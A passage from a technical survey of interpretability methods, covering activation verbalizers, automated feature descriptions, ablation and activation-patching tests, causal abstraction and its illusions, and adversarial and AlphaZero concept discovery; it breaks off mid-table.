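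*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the Jacobian lens did worse than the plain logit lens in all 11 layers tested on GPT-2 small. On GPT-2 medium it did better in only one of 23 layers, by a negligible margin. GPT-2 is much older and smaller than the Claude models, so this result doesn't contradict the findings for Claude, but it counts against assuming that the Jacobian lens improves on the logit lens in every model.

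### Models that put activations into words

A sentence can express more than a list of tokens, so some researchers train a language model to write one. *LatentQA* trained a model on question-answer pairs to answer open-ended questions about activations. This requires knowing the right answers beforehand, for instance because the prompt contained an instruction whose influence should show up in the activations. The question can also suggest an answer that the activation doesn't support.

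In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues used a reconstruction test in place of known answers. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, nobody can check directly whether a description of an activation is accurate, so the researchers count it as good if another model can rebuild the activation from it.

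The method uses two modules, which both start as copies of the model under study:

- The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
- The reconstructor reads only this description and produces a vector. It has the same layers as the original model up to the one where the activation came from, followed by a learned weighted sum.

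If h is the activation and z is the description, the loss is

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's vector. An SAE has the same kind of loss, but here a piece of text takes the place of the sparse code.

An ordinary model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a token, so the researchers began with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the information a language model would need to predict the next words. They then trained the verbalizer to write the summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. At this stage the descriptions typically accounted for 30–40% of the variation in the activations.

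The verbalizer and the reconstructor were then trained together. The verbalizer wrote several descriptions of each activation and received a higher reward for those from which the reconstructor could rebuild the activation with less error. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learned to rebuild activations more accurately from the descriptions. A penalty discouraged the verbalizer from drifting too far from its earlier way of writing. The descriptions eventually accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

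The loss does not require the text to be true. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "French" for every activation about Russian and "Russian" for every activation about French. If the reconstructor learned the same swapped meanings, the loss would be the same, much as rotating a latent space and its readout weights together leaves the output unchanged. The warm start and the penalty make ordinary meanings more likely, since both modules begin with the ability to use language normally. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved.

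Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such private codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to come from the words' ordinary meanings. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but weaker evidence against a consistent swap like the one above, which would survive translation.

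The descriptions contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which was not in the text. The theme was right, and a plausible false detail may help the reconstructor if it helps convey the theme. Deleting true statements harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual statements were false. The rate of false statements stayed roughly constant during training.

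Themes were more reliable than details, and statements that recurred across several neighbouring tokens were more often true. The researchers could establish this only for statements about the input text, because there is no text against which to check statements about what a model believes or plans. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it may infer things the activation doesn't encode. For example, it might infer that the user is Russian from an activation that encodes only "vodka".

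The descriptions can still help researchers form hypotheses. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one such case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, and before the user's message had given any plausible cue. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer. They later found such examples in the data, which provided the evidence for this explanation.

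A description of an activation mixes together everything the model encodes at one token. In *SAEVerbalizer* (August 2026), Meng, Guo and colleagues adapted the approach to single SAE features. They add a feature's decoder direction to a language model's activations while it processes a fixed prompt, and train the later layers to produce a description. They give the model no example texts for the feature.

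The training data were descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public collection. Other language models had written them from top examples. Meng and colleagues filtered the descriptions for quality and used up to 48,000 to train the largest model, Gemma 3 27B. On 1,000 new features that met the same standard, Gemma's descriptions agreed with Neuronpedia's in 52.3% of cases, up from 1.6% before training. A much smaller model, with 1 billion parameters, agreed in at most 19.6%.

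Agreement with an existing description does not measure correctness. For one feature, Neuronpedia's description was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" while the new one was "forever". The feature's strongest activation was always on that word, so the shorter description was probably better. For another, the verbalizer gave the prefix "gu-", and the feature was active at the start of unrelated words such as "guarana" and "gucci". But these are selected cases. A verbalizer that learns from descriptions based on top examples can learn the mistakes in them, and a measure of agreement would count a shared mistake as a success.

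### Where automated descriptions fail

A low score can mean that the description is bad or that the feature has no clear pattern to describe. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system to tell these cases apart. They applied it to all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B. Each feature came with three descriptions from different language models, scores for each description, and 20 example passages ranging from weak to strong activation.

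Three researchers with experience in interpretability each used the system for about two hours. They inspected features that it selected, and a classifier then extended their judgements to the rest. The final counts were:

| Judgement | First expert | Second expert | Third expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| No coherent pattern in the activations | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
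| Descriptions missed a pattern in spelling or form | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Descriptions missed a pattern in topic or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Two features split one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

According to these counts, only about half the features had a good description, and most failures came from the SAE rather than the models that wrote the descriptions. Better prompts would not help with a feature that has no coherent pattern.

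The totals are rough, though, because each expert reached a final judgement by hand on only about 100 features, and the classifier labelled the rest much less accurately. Only 18–24% of the hand-judged features had no coherent pattern, compared with 43–46% in the totals. Neither range is a good estimate of the true share, because the system did not choose the hand-judged features at random. But even among those features, all three experts found more that had no coherent pattern than had a pattern the description missed.

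Kim and colleagues also tried sorting the features by score alone and compared the result with a reference set of 233 features, which one of the researchers had labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. Sorting by score identified only 10% of the features without a coherent pattern and classed 58% of them as well explained, while the experts identified 67–87% of them. This is a serious weakness for anyone who uses a score to decide which descriptions to trust, although the reference labels are also a matter of judgement.

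Some failures appear only when features are compared. In one case, a feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which activated a different feature. Each feature's description was accurate for its own activations, but the two features split one pattern at an arbitrary point, as happens in SAEs when first-letter features show feature absorption.

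People also make mistakes when judging descriptions. One expert, who tended to read the descriptions before the examples, rejected the proposed description "missing" for one feature after finding few matches, but accepted it after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". The two experts who looked at the examples first did not have to reverse their judgements like this.

The largest category of failures may also contain features that have a meaning. The experts judged a feature's coherence from passages that activate it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that features best described by their outputs might need their own category. A feature that directs attention in many unrelated texts could look like noise in all 20 passages and still have a consistent effect on the next layer.

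## Testing whether the model uses a feature as its name says

A description can predict a feature's activations accurately and still be wrong about what the feature does. Suppose a language model has to continue "The keys next to the counter" with "is" or "are". Researchers find a direction along which the activations are larger when the subject is plural, and they name it "plural subject". To test the name, they have to change the activations along this direction and see whether the verb changes to match. They first need to decide what would make the name correct.

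### What makes a name correct

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation can be wrong about the property, at least in principle.

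Harding also turns each criterion into a test. Activations carry information about a property if a probe can predict the property from them on new inputs. The model uses that information if removing only that information makes the output worse in an expected way. An activation misrepresents the property if correcting it makes the output better in an expected way. For example, suppose BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, possibly because its activations mark "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activations so that probes identify the word as a noun should raise the probability that BERT gives to "grammatical".

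Each criterion excludes a different kind of wrong name. "Plural subject" fails the information criterion if the direction has the same values for singular and plural subjects, and the use criterion if the values differ but the choice of verb doesn't depend on them. The misrepresentation criterion matters when the feature is active on the wrong inputs, such as the singular noun "news". If the model then writes "are", and lowering the feature's value corrects the verb to "is", the model mistakenly treated "news" as plural and the name can be kept. If lowering the value makes no difference, "words ending in s" may be a better name. Without a notion of error, someone could defend any name by adding the exceptions to it, as in "plural subjects or *news*".

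Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, leaves out misrepresentation and proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanisms behind that behaviour.

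Yetman uses the example of a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the ink available at the printing works, but nobody's route through the city depends on that information, so "record of ink supplies" would be the wrong name for the map. Somebody could also use the map to soak up spilled milk, a real effect that has nothing to do with streets. Similarly, "plural subject" would be the wrong name for a direction if removing it made the model get the verb wrong only by making all its grammar worse.

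Yetman drops misrepresentation as a requirement because a system can fail with an accurate representation and succeed with an inaccurate one. A driver who consistently misreads an accurate map will get lost, while a driver who keeps to the highways will do well with a map that is wrong about all the other roads. This is a good objection to explaining every failure by misrepresentation. But Harding requires only that error be possible, and the highway example assumes that a map can be wrong.

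Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, while Yetman wants a representation to help explain behaviour across many tasks. A direction that affects the model's choice between "is" and "are", but not between "it" and "them", could satisfy Harding's criteria for the verb task. Yetman would have more reason to doubt the name "plural subject", which suggests a more general role.

### Removing a feature

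The most direct test of whether a model uses a feature is ablation, which removes the feature from the layer's activation vector. Suppose the vector is (2, 1) and the feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8). The feature's value is then 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), where the feature's value is 0, and the model continues its computation with this new vector. Researchers sometimes set the value to its average instead. This disrupts the model less if the value is normally far from zero, because the later layers would never have received a zero during training.

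If ablating a direction makes the output worse, something along that direction mattered, but not necessarily what the feature's name suggests. Harding considers a model that continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If ablation makes the two equally likely, the model has probably lost track of the subject's number. If it changes the split to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the output is also worse, but the tense has changed and the number is intact. So researchers need to work out beforehand which change would support the name.

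An ablation can also produce the expected change for the wrong reason. In another of Harding's examples, BERT has to complete "The man with the children … at us" with either "waves" or "wave". Removing information about number might also scramble the information about which noun the verb belongs to. BERT would then assign the two verbs about equal probability, just as it would if it had lost only the number. Harding therefore requires an ablation to leave the predictions of probes for all other properties nearly unchanged. Nobody can train a probe for every property, so in practice researchers have to choose the properties that figure in rival explanations.

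A single direction may not contain everything the model encodes about a property. Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced, tries to remove it all:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing.
4. Run the model on the altered activations and measure how much worse it gets.
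5. Remove the same number of random dimensions for comparison.

Suppose a model chooses the right verb 95% of the time. Its accuracy falls to 60% when researchers remove 30 dimensions that encode grammatical number, but only to 90% when they remove 30 random dimensions. Removing 30 dimensions of any kind would therefore explain about 5 points of the first drop, and the other 30 points come from something about the number dimensions in particular.

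According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), Elazar and colleagues found that how well a probe predicts a property need not correlate with how much the task depends on that property. Later work added that an ablation must remove the property completely as well as selectively. For example, if the model keeps a nonlinear copy of grammatical number that linear probes miss, it may still use that copy to produce the correct verb form after the ablation. An ablation without any effect is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a property.

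### A truth probe in pieces

A probe's direction may combine features that the model uses with features that it doesn't use. Tiwari and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds in a truth probe that Lennart Bürger and colleagues developed in 2024. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct statements and their negations, on topics such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. The probe scored 0.98 at separating true statements from false ones, where guessing would score 0.5.

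They then ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE for the same layer in two ways. The probe ranking used the size of w · dᵢ, where w is the probe's direction and dᵢ is the feature's. The model ranking used the gradient, which is how fast the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False" changes as the feature's activation changes.

One ranking ordered the features by how close they are to the probe's direction, and the other by how sensitive the model is to them. The two rankings shared 2 of their top 16 features, 12 of their top 100 and 22 of their top 200, where chance would give about 0.02, 0.6 and 2.4. The overlap of about 12% is far more than chance, but most of the features closest to the probe's direction are not among those to which the model is most sensitive.

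Ablation showed that this difference matters. Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it on 27%. Removing equally large sets changed 6% of answers when the features came only from the probe's ranking and 1% when they were random. The model still gave a valid "True" or "False" every time. But removing the features that came only from the probe's ranking changed the probe's own score by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features.

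The 27% is close to the best case. The share of changed answers peaked at 31% when 96 shared features were removed, then fell to 10% with all 126 removed, because the lower-ranked ones pushed the answer the other way. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half the statements and removed them on the other half, the shared features still changed more answers than the probe-only features (12.2% against 8.5%), but the gap was much smaller.

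Ranking features by w · dᵢ also ignores how active they are. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 contributes nothing to the probe's score if it is inactive, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 10 contributes 3. Tiwari and colleagues therefore trained a mask to pick the features that actually contribute most to the probe's score. They compared it with other sets of 16 features:

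| Features removed | Answers changed | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the mask | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Top of the probe ranking | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Top of the model ranking | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing the mask's features had nearly the same effect as removing the whole probe direction, which changed 18.1% of answers. So the probe had found something the model uses, and the mask recovered much of it from the probe's own score. The shortcut that failed was reading a probe's weights without checking how active the features are, which is a narrower result than the paper's title suggests. The gradient alone was also a poor guide, probably because it measures the effect of a tiny change while ablation makes a large one.

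The direction of the changes suggests that "pushes towards the answer *True*" is a better name for the shared features than "the statement is true". Before ablation, the model answered "True" to 710 of 800 statements and "False" to 90. Removing the features changed 86 of the "True" answers to "False" (12%) and 4 of the "False" answers to "True" (4%). A model instructed to answer incorrectly should treat evidence that a statement is true as a reason to say "False", so removing this evidence should have produced more "True" answers, not fewer. However, the model followed the instruction only partly and gave the factually correct answer 40% of the time, so the test doesn't clearly show which name is better.

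These results all come from one probe, one layer and one SAE. Tiwari and colleagues left out a second probe, though it was at least 98% accurate in training, because its most important features changed with a setting that limits the size of its weights. Its top 30 features with no limit and its top 30 with the strictest limit they tried had an overlap score of only 0.07, where 1 means identical sets. So there may be no definite answer to which features some probes rely on.

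### Steering and swapping

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, as Nanda and colleagues did to flip discs in Othello-GPT. If adding the "plural subject" direction changes "is" to "are", the direction can control the verb. But the same change would occur if the direction represented a plural verb and had no connection with subjects. The result may also depend on the size of the multiple, as it did for Hewitt's vector with four tasks. Steering can also fail for a property that a probe detects accurately, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*.

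*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a feature's input side, which is how its value depends on the input, from its output side, which is how its value affects the result. Top examples and probes test the input side, and steering tests the output side. A swap, also called an interchange intervention or activation patching, tests both together because it takes the new value from a real input.

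Suppose the base sentence is "The key next to the counter", with the activation (2, 1), and the source sentence is "The keys next to the counter", with the activation (−1, 2). The direction is (0.6, 0.8) again, but this time smaller values go with plural subjects. The swap has four steps:

1. Measure both activations along the direction. The base has the value 2, and the source has −1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.
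2. Change the base's value to the source's. The difference is −1, so the new activation is (2, 1) − (0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, 0.2).
3. Let the model finish its computation for the base sentence from this activation.
4. Check whether the verb has changed from "is" to "are".

Suppose researchers do this for 100 pairs in which one subject is singular and the other plural. If the name is right and the direction contains all the information the model uses about grammatical number, the verb should change every time. It changes in 62 pairs. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 52% and 71%.

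The 62% should also be compared with how often the swap changes the verb when it shouldn't. Suppose there are 100 further pairs in which both subjects are singular, so the verb should stay the same. If the verb changes on 5 of them, the swap gives the right result on 62 + 95 = 157 of 200 pairs, or 78.5%. If it changes on 60 of them, the swap gives the right result on only 62 + 40 = 102 pairs, or 51%. That is about chance, and the swap probably disturbs the verb regardless of the subjects' number.

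The 38 failures can be more informative than the average. Suppose the verb changed on 60 of the 64 original pairs with regular plurals, such as "keys", but on only 2 of the 36 with irregular plurals, such as "children". The direction then mostly tracks the ending "-s", so "plural subject" is too broad a name. If the failures had been spread evenly over all kinds of noun, it would be more likely that the model stores some information about grammatical number along other directions. The name might then be right for a larger set of directions that includes this one.

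### Testing a whole algorithm

Feature names usually come in groups. For example, the claim that a model finds whether the subject is singular or plural and then uses this to choose a verb describes a small algorithm, with a step for each name. The theory of causal abstraction defines when such an algorithm correctly describes a network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents this theory as a common language for interpretability research, partly to protect against "just-so stories" that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings.

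*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the example of an algorithm that takes two pairs of binary digits, (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄). B₁ is 1 if x₁ = x₂ and 0 otherwise, and B₂ is defined the same way for x₃ and x₄. The answer C is 1 if B₁ = B₂ and 0 otherwise.

They also give a network that carries out this algorithm without a neuron for B₁. One neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and another computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both output 0 if x₁ and x₂ are equal, and one of them outputs 1 if they differ. Two more neurons do the same for x₃ and x₄. The later layers output 0.01 if exactly one pair differs and 0 otherwise, so an output of 0 stands for C = 1.

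Let the base input be (1, 1, 0, 0) and the source input (1, 0, 0, 0). In the base input both pairs are equal, so the output is 0. The source input gives the first two neurons the values 1 and 0. When we copy these values into the run on the base input, exactly one pair appears to differ, so the output is 0.01, which stands for C = 0. The matching change in the algorithm sets B₁ to 0 and leaves B₂ at 1. This also gives C = 0, so the network and the algorithm give the same result.

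The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if they agree in this way for every intervention that the definition covers:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, *i* is an intervention on the network and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. The function τ translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. So running the altered network and then translating the result must give the same values as running the altered algorithm.

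In this network, "the first two digits are equal" is a correct name for the first two neurons together but not for either one alone. The neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) outputs 0 when the digits are equal, but also when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1.

Agreement on interventions is a much stricter standard than agreement on ordinary outputs. A table of the answers for all 16 possible inputs would give the same outputs as the algorithm, but it has no step that corresponds to B₁. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) similarly call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the model's outputs, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations layer by layer.

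Nobody knows beforehand which directions in a trained network correspond to B₁. Distributed alignment search looks for them by rotating the latent space, swapping values along some of the new axes, and training the rotation until the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of new pairs on which the outputs match, like the 78.5% in the verb example. Because the method searches for swaps that work, it may find some that work for the wrong reason.

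### Swaps that work for the wrong reason

In 2024 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion", in which a swap changes the output as expected, but through a direction that the model doesn't normally use. For example, suppose a very small network has a layer with activations (x, 0, x), where x is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one. The network outputs "are" if 2h₂ + h₃ is positive and "is" if it is negative, where h₂ and h₃ are the second and third activations.

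Of the three neurons, the first tracks number but has no effect on the verb. The second could affect the verb but stays at 0 for every ordinary input, so Makelov and colleagues would call it dormant. Only the third both tracks number and affects the verb.

The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) combines the first two neurons. The base sentence is singular, with the activation (−1, 0, −1), and the source is plural, with (1, 0, 1). Their values along this direction are −0.71 and 0.71. The swap therefore adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71, 0), or about (1, 1, 0), to the base and produces (0, 1, −1). The verb's score is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, so "is" changes to "are". Swapping from a singular source into a plural base likewise changes "are" to "is". The direction would therefore score 100%, although the network's usual choice of verb depends entirely on the third neuron.

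Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention may involve directions with no effect on the output (the network's null space) without being misleading. To see why this is plausible, suppose a layer has two neurons whose activations are (−1, −1) for a singular subject and (1, 1) for a plural one, and later layers use only the first neuron. The activations vary along (0.71, 0.71), whose second component has no effect on the output. Swapping in the plural value along this direction turns (−1, −1) into (1, 1), so the verb changes because the later layers receive the same activation that a plural subject would produce.

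The reply shows that a direction shouldn't be rejected just because part of it has no effect. But it doesn't solve the problem in the network with the dormant neuron, where the swap produced (0, 1, −1), an activation that no ordinary sentence would cause. Researchers can look for such cases by comparing the activations after a swap with those that real inputs produce, and by swapping each part of the direction separately. In the dormant example, swapping either of the first two neurons alone doesn't affect the verb.

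*Parasite Features*, from November 2026, describes a related illusion that doesn't need a dormant direction. Suppose a model encodes the subject's gender along one direction and its number along another, and only number affects the verb. The activation is (−2, −1) for "The man next to the counter" and (2, −1) for "The woman next to the counter". A negative second coordinate produces "is" and a positive one produces "are", so the model correctly uses "is" in both sentences.

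A swap from the woman to the man along (0.71, 0.71) adds (2, 2) and produces (0, 1), so the verb becomes "are". It looks as if the subject's feminine gender made the verb plural, which is not a rule of English or of this model. The direction responds to the difference in gender and moves the activation along the number axis, a combination that Sutter and colleagues call a parasite feature. Swapping gender alone gives (2, −1), and the verb stays "is".

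They found parasite features in language models using distributed alignment search, both in a grammatical agreement task and in the addition of two-digit numbers. Their maps were linear and only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a feature must match an algorithm under intervention to be faithful, but that matching is not enough. So a high score, whether 62% or 100%, would not by itself have shown that the name "plural subject" was right.

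### Maps that fit any algorithm

The problem becomes worse if the map from activations to variables can be nonlinear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task can then count as an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The proof also makes some fairly mild assumptions, for example that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, and that every possible output can be reached from some activation in each layer.

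Each input produces a different activation vector, so a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from the vector, work out the algorithm's variables and put them on separate axes. After a swap, the inverse map returns an activation that makes the network give the required output. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network supplies little more than a vector that identifies the input and the final answer.

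To see whether such maps can be learned, the researchers trained them on Pythia language models, using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear, then uses that order to choose a name. With nonlinear maps, this algorithm fit models with random weights perfectly. It also fit, less accurately, trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which cannot do the task.

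Nonlinear maps also removed a difference between layers. In small networks that compared pairs of vectors, much like the algorithm with B₁ and B₂, linear maps worked well in the early layers and much worse in the third, which looked like evidence about where the network makes the comparisons. Nonlinear maps worked almost perfectly in all three. One algorithm, which required the network to keep a copy of its first input, stayed at about 50% even with nonlinear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues suspect that those maps were too small.

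A similar worry is much older than neural networks. According to Geiger and colleagues, philosophers once proposed that a physical system performs a computation if its states map onto the computation's states in the right way. "Triviality arguments" then convinced many of them that such mappings are too easy to find.

Geiger and colleagues also give a small example in which the choice of variables determines whether the first comparison affects the answer. A variant of their algorithm computes the answer, D₂, directly from the four digits and copies it to the output. It also computes D₁, which is 1 if the first two digits are equal, but never uses it. D₁ and D₂ are equal exactly when x₃ = x₄, so together they determine B₂. When rewritten in terms of B₁ and B₂, the variant becomes the original algorithm, in which the first comparison does affect the answer. This is because changing B₁ while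 holding B₂ fixed changes both D₁ and D₂, and D₂ is the answer.

One response is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model tested, with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the beginning. Linear maps were therefore more informative here, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues admit that they have no formal argument for preferring them. A linear map would also miss any information stored nonlinearly, and parasite features show that linear maps can also mislead.

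A better response is to test the map on different material. The nonlinear map had low accuracy when the test sentences contained none of the names used in training. A map that had captured how the model tracks the order of names should have worked for new ones. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that generalisation and prediction are the best basis for deciding which mappings to accept. The test can still pass a bad map, since the maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, so researchers have to judge how different the new material must be. They can also fit the same map to a random network, much as they would use a control task to check a probe.

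### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues match claims about models to evidence using the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It separates associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about individual cases. Their main example is refusal, in which a model declines to answer a harmful request:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
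|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | This intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the mechanism of refusal, or the effect will hold for new ways of getting round it |
| A particular change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt | The change would have worked in that case | It would work on other prompts |

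By this standard, a good description score for an SAE feature is only evidence of association. Ablating a circuit gives evidence of what an intervention does, but a different circuit might have the same effect. Joshi and colleagues argue that neither description scores nor interventions can precisely determine a feature's meaning.

They compare the situation to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Similarly, an experiment can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in its examples, and 100 pairs with only regular plurals could not have separated "plural subject" from "ends in -s".

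## Features that no existing word fits

Tests like these can only compare names that somebody has thought of. In Othello-GPT, "mine" worked better than "black", and both words already existed. The feature-first approach that Otsuka describes has to start with a feature somebody can identify, so a network may rely on something that has no name.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Early evidence of such features came from adversarial attacks on image networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the attacks exploit real patterns in photographs that help predict the right answer but that people cannot perceive. Many researchers had previously attributed the networks' errors to quirks of high-dimensional spaces or of limited training data.

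They count any function that turns a picture into a number as a feature. Suppose there are two classes, with labels *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, and a feature *f* has an average of 0. The feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

and robustly useful if this still holds, for some positive number γ, after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to every picture:

average of the minimum of y · f(x + δ) ≥ γ

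For example, pointed ears might score 0.8, and small changes to the picture might reduce that only to 0.7. A faint texture might score 0.5, but an attacker could lower it to −0.4, so that it points to the wrong class. Ordinary training uses both features because the loss depends only on unaltered pictures.

To test whether such fragile features are enough to classify photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets from existing ones. One source was CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They treated each photograph in the same way:

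1. Choose a target class, such as *cat* for a photograph of a dog.
2. Change the pixels very slightly, until an ordinary trained network classifies the photograph as a cat.
3. Label the altered photograph "cat".

To a person, the resulting photographs appear to have the wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues made two versions of the set, one with target classes chosen at random and one in which all photographs from the same original class had the same target. They trained new networks on each version and tested them on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs.

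| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The version with fixed targets has the lowest accuracy, but it is more convincing than the version with random targets. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that relies on visible features will call an ordinary dog a cat, so the networks that got 43.7% right must have used something else. With random targets, the altered pixels might have carried a little visible information about the target class, and Gabriel Goh found that this could account for a small part of the accuracy.

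The same idea explains why a picture altered to fool one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the dataset with fixed targets. Attacks on the original network more often fooled the designs that learned more from this dataset, as one would expect if the networks pick up similar patterns. Explaining these classifiers only in terms of ears and tails therefore leaves out part of what they use.

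Not every attack works this way. Preetum Nakkiran made altered pictures from which a new network could not learn to classify ordinary ones, so some adversarial examples may be flaws in one network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) suggests that if a network stores features in overlapping directions, a small change to the input might disturb many of them at once. An explanation based only on how one network stores features would still have to account for why a new network can learn about real dogs and cats from other altered pictures.

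*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) accepts that the features are predictive and calls for a theory of artefacts in deep learning. An artefact can be predictive without being a property of the thing in the picture. Suppose most of the ship photographs in a collection went through the same compression program, which left a faint grid. The grid would predict *ship* on new photographs from that collection, but not on photographs from elsewhere. Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks on photographs from the same collections as the training photographs, so their results cannot separate artefacts from imperceptible properties of ships. The difference matters for naming, because once someone traces the grid to its cause, they can call it a "compression grid".

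### Chess concepts taught by example

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that probes could recover many human chess concepts from its activations, although the program had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that human players lack.

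AlphaZero combines a network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues began with positions where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. For each position they compared the continuation that the search chose with weaker ones that it rejected, and assumed that some concept explained the choice. They then looked for the vector *v* with the smallest total of absolute values such that

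v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step *t*

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations along the chosen and rejected lines. (A vector of zeros meets this condition too, but is useless.) Suppose the chosen line has the activations (3, 1) and (4, 2), and the rejected line has (1, 2) and (2, 3). The vector (1, 0) then works, because 3 is more than 1 and 4 is more than 2. If the point of the plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

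Most of these vectors were of little use, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. One filter tested whether a concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplify the concept. They trained this "student" on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the article, reports that this test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

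The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in each set. A concept passed if the directions from AlphaZero's games always rebuilt it with less error, however many directions were used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so out of 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would pass both filters. People may still know a concept that is rare in their games. Schut and colleagues note that human players often prefer a safer move to the best one, so a player might understand a plan and still avoid it.

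Four of the world's top grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four of them, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. With 12 or 16 puzzles in each phase, the percentages in the 2023 version correspond to these numbers:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
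|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
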